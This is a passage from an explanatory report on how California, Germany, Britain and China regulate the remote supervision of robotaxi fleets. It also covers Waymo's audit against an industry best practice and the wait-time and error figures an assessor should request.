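Police can now issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless vehicle break a traffic law. These notices could provide an outside record of failures that raised no alarm. However, police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV relies on the company to forward the notice, normally within 72 hours. The rules set no penalty for the violation itself.

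Before April the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, but it can now also reduce the size of a fleet or restrict where, when and in what weather it operates. A restriction such as November's freeway order gives a company a reason to fix one dangerous behaviour while the rest of its service keeps running.

### The staffing ratio that California dropped

California's legislature also considered a fixed ratio. As of May 2026, Senate Bill 1246 would have required one remote assistant or remote driver for every five robotaxis. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) cites the Coventry experiment, in which people monitored five to seven vehicles well, but the committee recommended removing the ratio. It argued that the same research suggested more vehicles per person was still safe, that vehicles would improve, and that the state should first see how the 30-second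 rule worked.

The experiment supports neither side well, because its participants watched vehicles continuously, while most robotaxi supervisors answer requests. Under a rule requiring one person for every five vehicles, Waymo's 3,000 vehicles would have needed 600 people on duty instead of 70. If the rule had counted only moving vehicles, they would have needed about 240 to 320.

A fixed ratio also doesn't account for how often vehicles request help. At one supervisor for every 40 vehicles, the example fleet would have 25 supervisors and only enough requests to keep about three of them busy. A fleet of the same size with ten times as many requests would need at least 32 supervisors to keep up, but 25 would still satisfy the rule.

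With one supervisor for every five vehicles, the example fleet would have 200 supervisors, each busy for less than a minute an hour. They could easily handle a tenfold surge, which is the best argument for a strict ratio. Inspectors can also check a ratio by counting people and vehicles. But a company that improved its software could not reduce its staff, so it would have less reason to reduce how often its vehicles need help.

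The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected to an early version of the bill because it set fixed requirements instead of performance standards. The final law is closer to a performance standard. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) contains no ratio, although the website's summary still mentions one to three.

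Companies will have to have enough remote assistants or remote drivers available to "immediately respond to all calls or incidents" for which vehicles or people request their support, except during a wider telecommunications failure outside the company's control. The law does not define "immediately". The example fleet would need 15 supervisors on an ordinary day, and 61 during a tenfold surge, to have someone free for all but one request in a million. The number of supervisors needed to meet the standard therefore depends heavily on how large a surge the company has to prepare for.

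Enforcement of this duty is also fairly weak. Cities can seek up to $5,000 for each failure to send a technician when the law requires one, and up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official has requested a technician. Neither penalty applies to slow answers to vehicles. Robotaxi companies must instead certify their own compliance when they renew or expand their permits.

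The law requires remote drivers, but not remote assistants, to be in the United States, so Waymo can keep its centres in the Philippines. The final text also drops the May version's requirement for monthly statistics on incidents in which remote staff exercised control. Companies will instead send the DMV quarterly records of immobilisations, obstructions and similar events, along with technicians' response times. The public will still not learn how often vehicles request help.

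### Rules in Germany, Britain and China

Germany's rules focus on the vehicle's ability to stop safely and on the qualifications of its technical supervisor. The supervisor needs a driving licence and a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree or a state-certified technician's diploma. The law does not limit how many vehicles one supervisor may oversee or set a response time, because the vehicles must not depend on urgent intervention.

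German law also requires a vehicle in a minimal risk condition to stop in the safest place possible. By contrast, the California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of the state's regulations, defines the condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. A vehicle stopped in a traffic lane could arguably meet that definition, even though it might block an ambulance.

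Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. When a vehicle has no driver on board, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The act leaves staffing and staff qualifications to later regulations. In 2025, the government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. The act also makes it an offence to withhold or falsify safety information, which could make British disclosures more reliable than voluntary letters.

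China's Ministry of Transport issued a trial guide in December 2023 that allows remote safety staff for driverless taxis if the city government agrees. It requires at least one person for every three vehicles. Pony.ai's ratio in early 2024 matched that limit, but Pony.ai and WeRide have since reported ratios of 20 and 40 vehicles per person, far above it. Cities may have approved looser terms, or the companies may count different staff. The companies do not say which in their statements.

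| Rule | What it limits | What a company can neglect while complying |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2026 | Response time to officials, staff qualifications | Vehicles that wait a long time and then drive on |
| California, from July 2028 | Response to all requests, obstruction of emergency work | Surges larger than those it planned for, unless the DMV objects |
| Germany | Staff qualifications, the vehicle's safe stop | The combined effect of many vehicles stopping at once |
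| Britain, the 2024 act | Overall safety | Waiting times, until regulations or licences cover them |
| China, the 2023 guide | Vehicles per person | How often vehicles request help and whether the answers are right |

### The industry's best practice and Waymo's audit

American companies also refer to their own standard, a best practice for remote assistance published in 2023 by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group. Interiano writes that Aurora led the work because the industry needed to distinguish remote assistance from remote control. Under the practice, a person may give a vehicle information or advice, but the vehicle does all the driving and decides how to carry out the advice safely. The document also gives guidance on training and on responding to a vehicle's request for help.

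Supervisors can follow the practice and still give wrong answers. The supervisor in Austin gave information and the vehicle did the driving, as the practice describes.

In 2025, Waymo had the certification organisation TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance against the AVSC practice. McNamara told Markey that the auditors assessed training and daily procedures, spent several days at one of the centres and checked that the work was remote assistance rather than remote driving. The audit, which also covered cybersecurity, confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed the AVSC document. Waymo believes it was the first company to undergo such an audit.

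McNamara's description does not mention measurements of wrong answers, waiting times or performance in an alarm flood. Waymo announced the audit in November 2025, before the blackout and the wrong answer in Austin, so the audit could not have considered either. The audit is good evidence that Waymo had organised training and procedures, but weak evidence that supervisors answer correctly or that enough of them are available in an emergency.

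### Figures an assessor should request

A regulator, insurer or city that assesses a fleet needs figures on results as well as procedures. It should request them broken down by city, month and software version, with the underlying counts and definitions. Companies could provide the most sensitive figures in confidence.

Average wait times are not enough. With five supervisors, the example fleet's mean wait is 4.4 seconds, but 5% of requests wait longer than 27 seconds, and 1%, or about 90 a day, wait longer than 53 seconds.

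Even the 99th-percentile wait for a month may not reveal dangerously long waits during a surge. Suppose the fleet has six supervisors and, once a month, requests arrive at ten times the usual rate for 15 minutes. Some vehicles would wait more than half an hour, but the surge and its backlog would affect less than 1% of the month's requests, so the 99th percentile would still be under a minute. An assessor therefore also needs evidence from the worst hour or from a realistic drill.

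Each figure in the table can also mislead on its own, so the last column lists what to check.

| Figure | Reason to request it | What could make it look too good |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per 1,000 miles, by class | Together with handling times, it shows how many supervisors the fleet needs | A higher alarm threshold, which causes more misses |
| Predictive value, by class | It shows how many alarms supervisors must dismiss to find a real one | A threshold that catches only obvious trouble |
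| Waiting time at the 95th and 99th percentiles | Long waits leave vehicles in traffic even when the average is short | Leaving out requests that vehicles withdrew after a long wait |
| Wrong answers by people and by automation, by class | A wrong answer can set a safely stopped vehicle moving | Counting agreement between people and automation as proof that both are right |
| Highest load handled, with the longest wait | It shows whether the operation can cope with a blackout or storm | A drill in which every vehicle has the same easy question |
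| Silent failures found by random review, with the hours reviewed | Alarm records cannot reveal trouble that raised no alarm | Reviewing too few hours to find rare failures |
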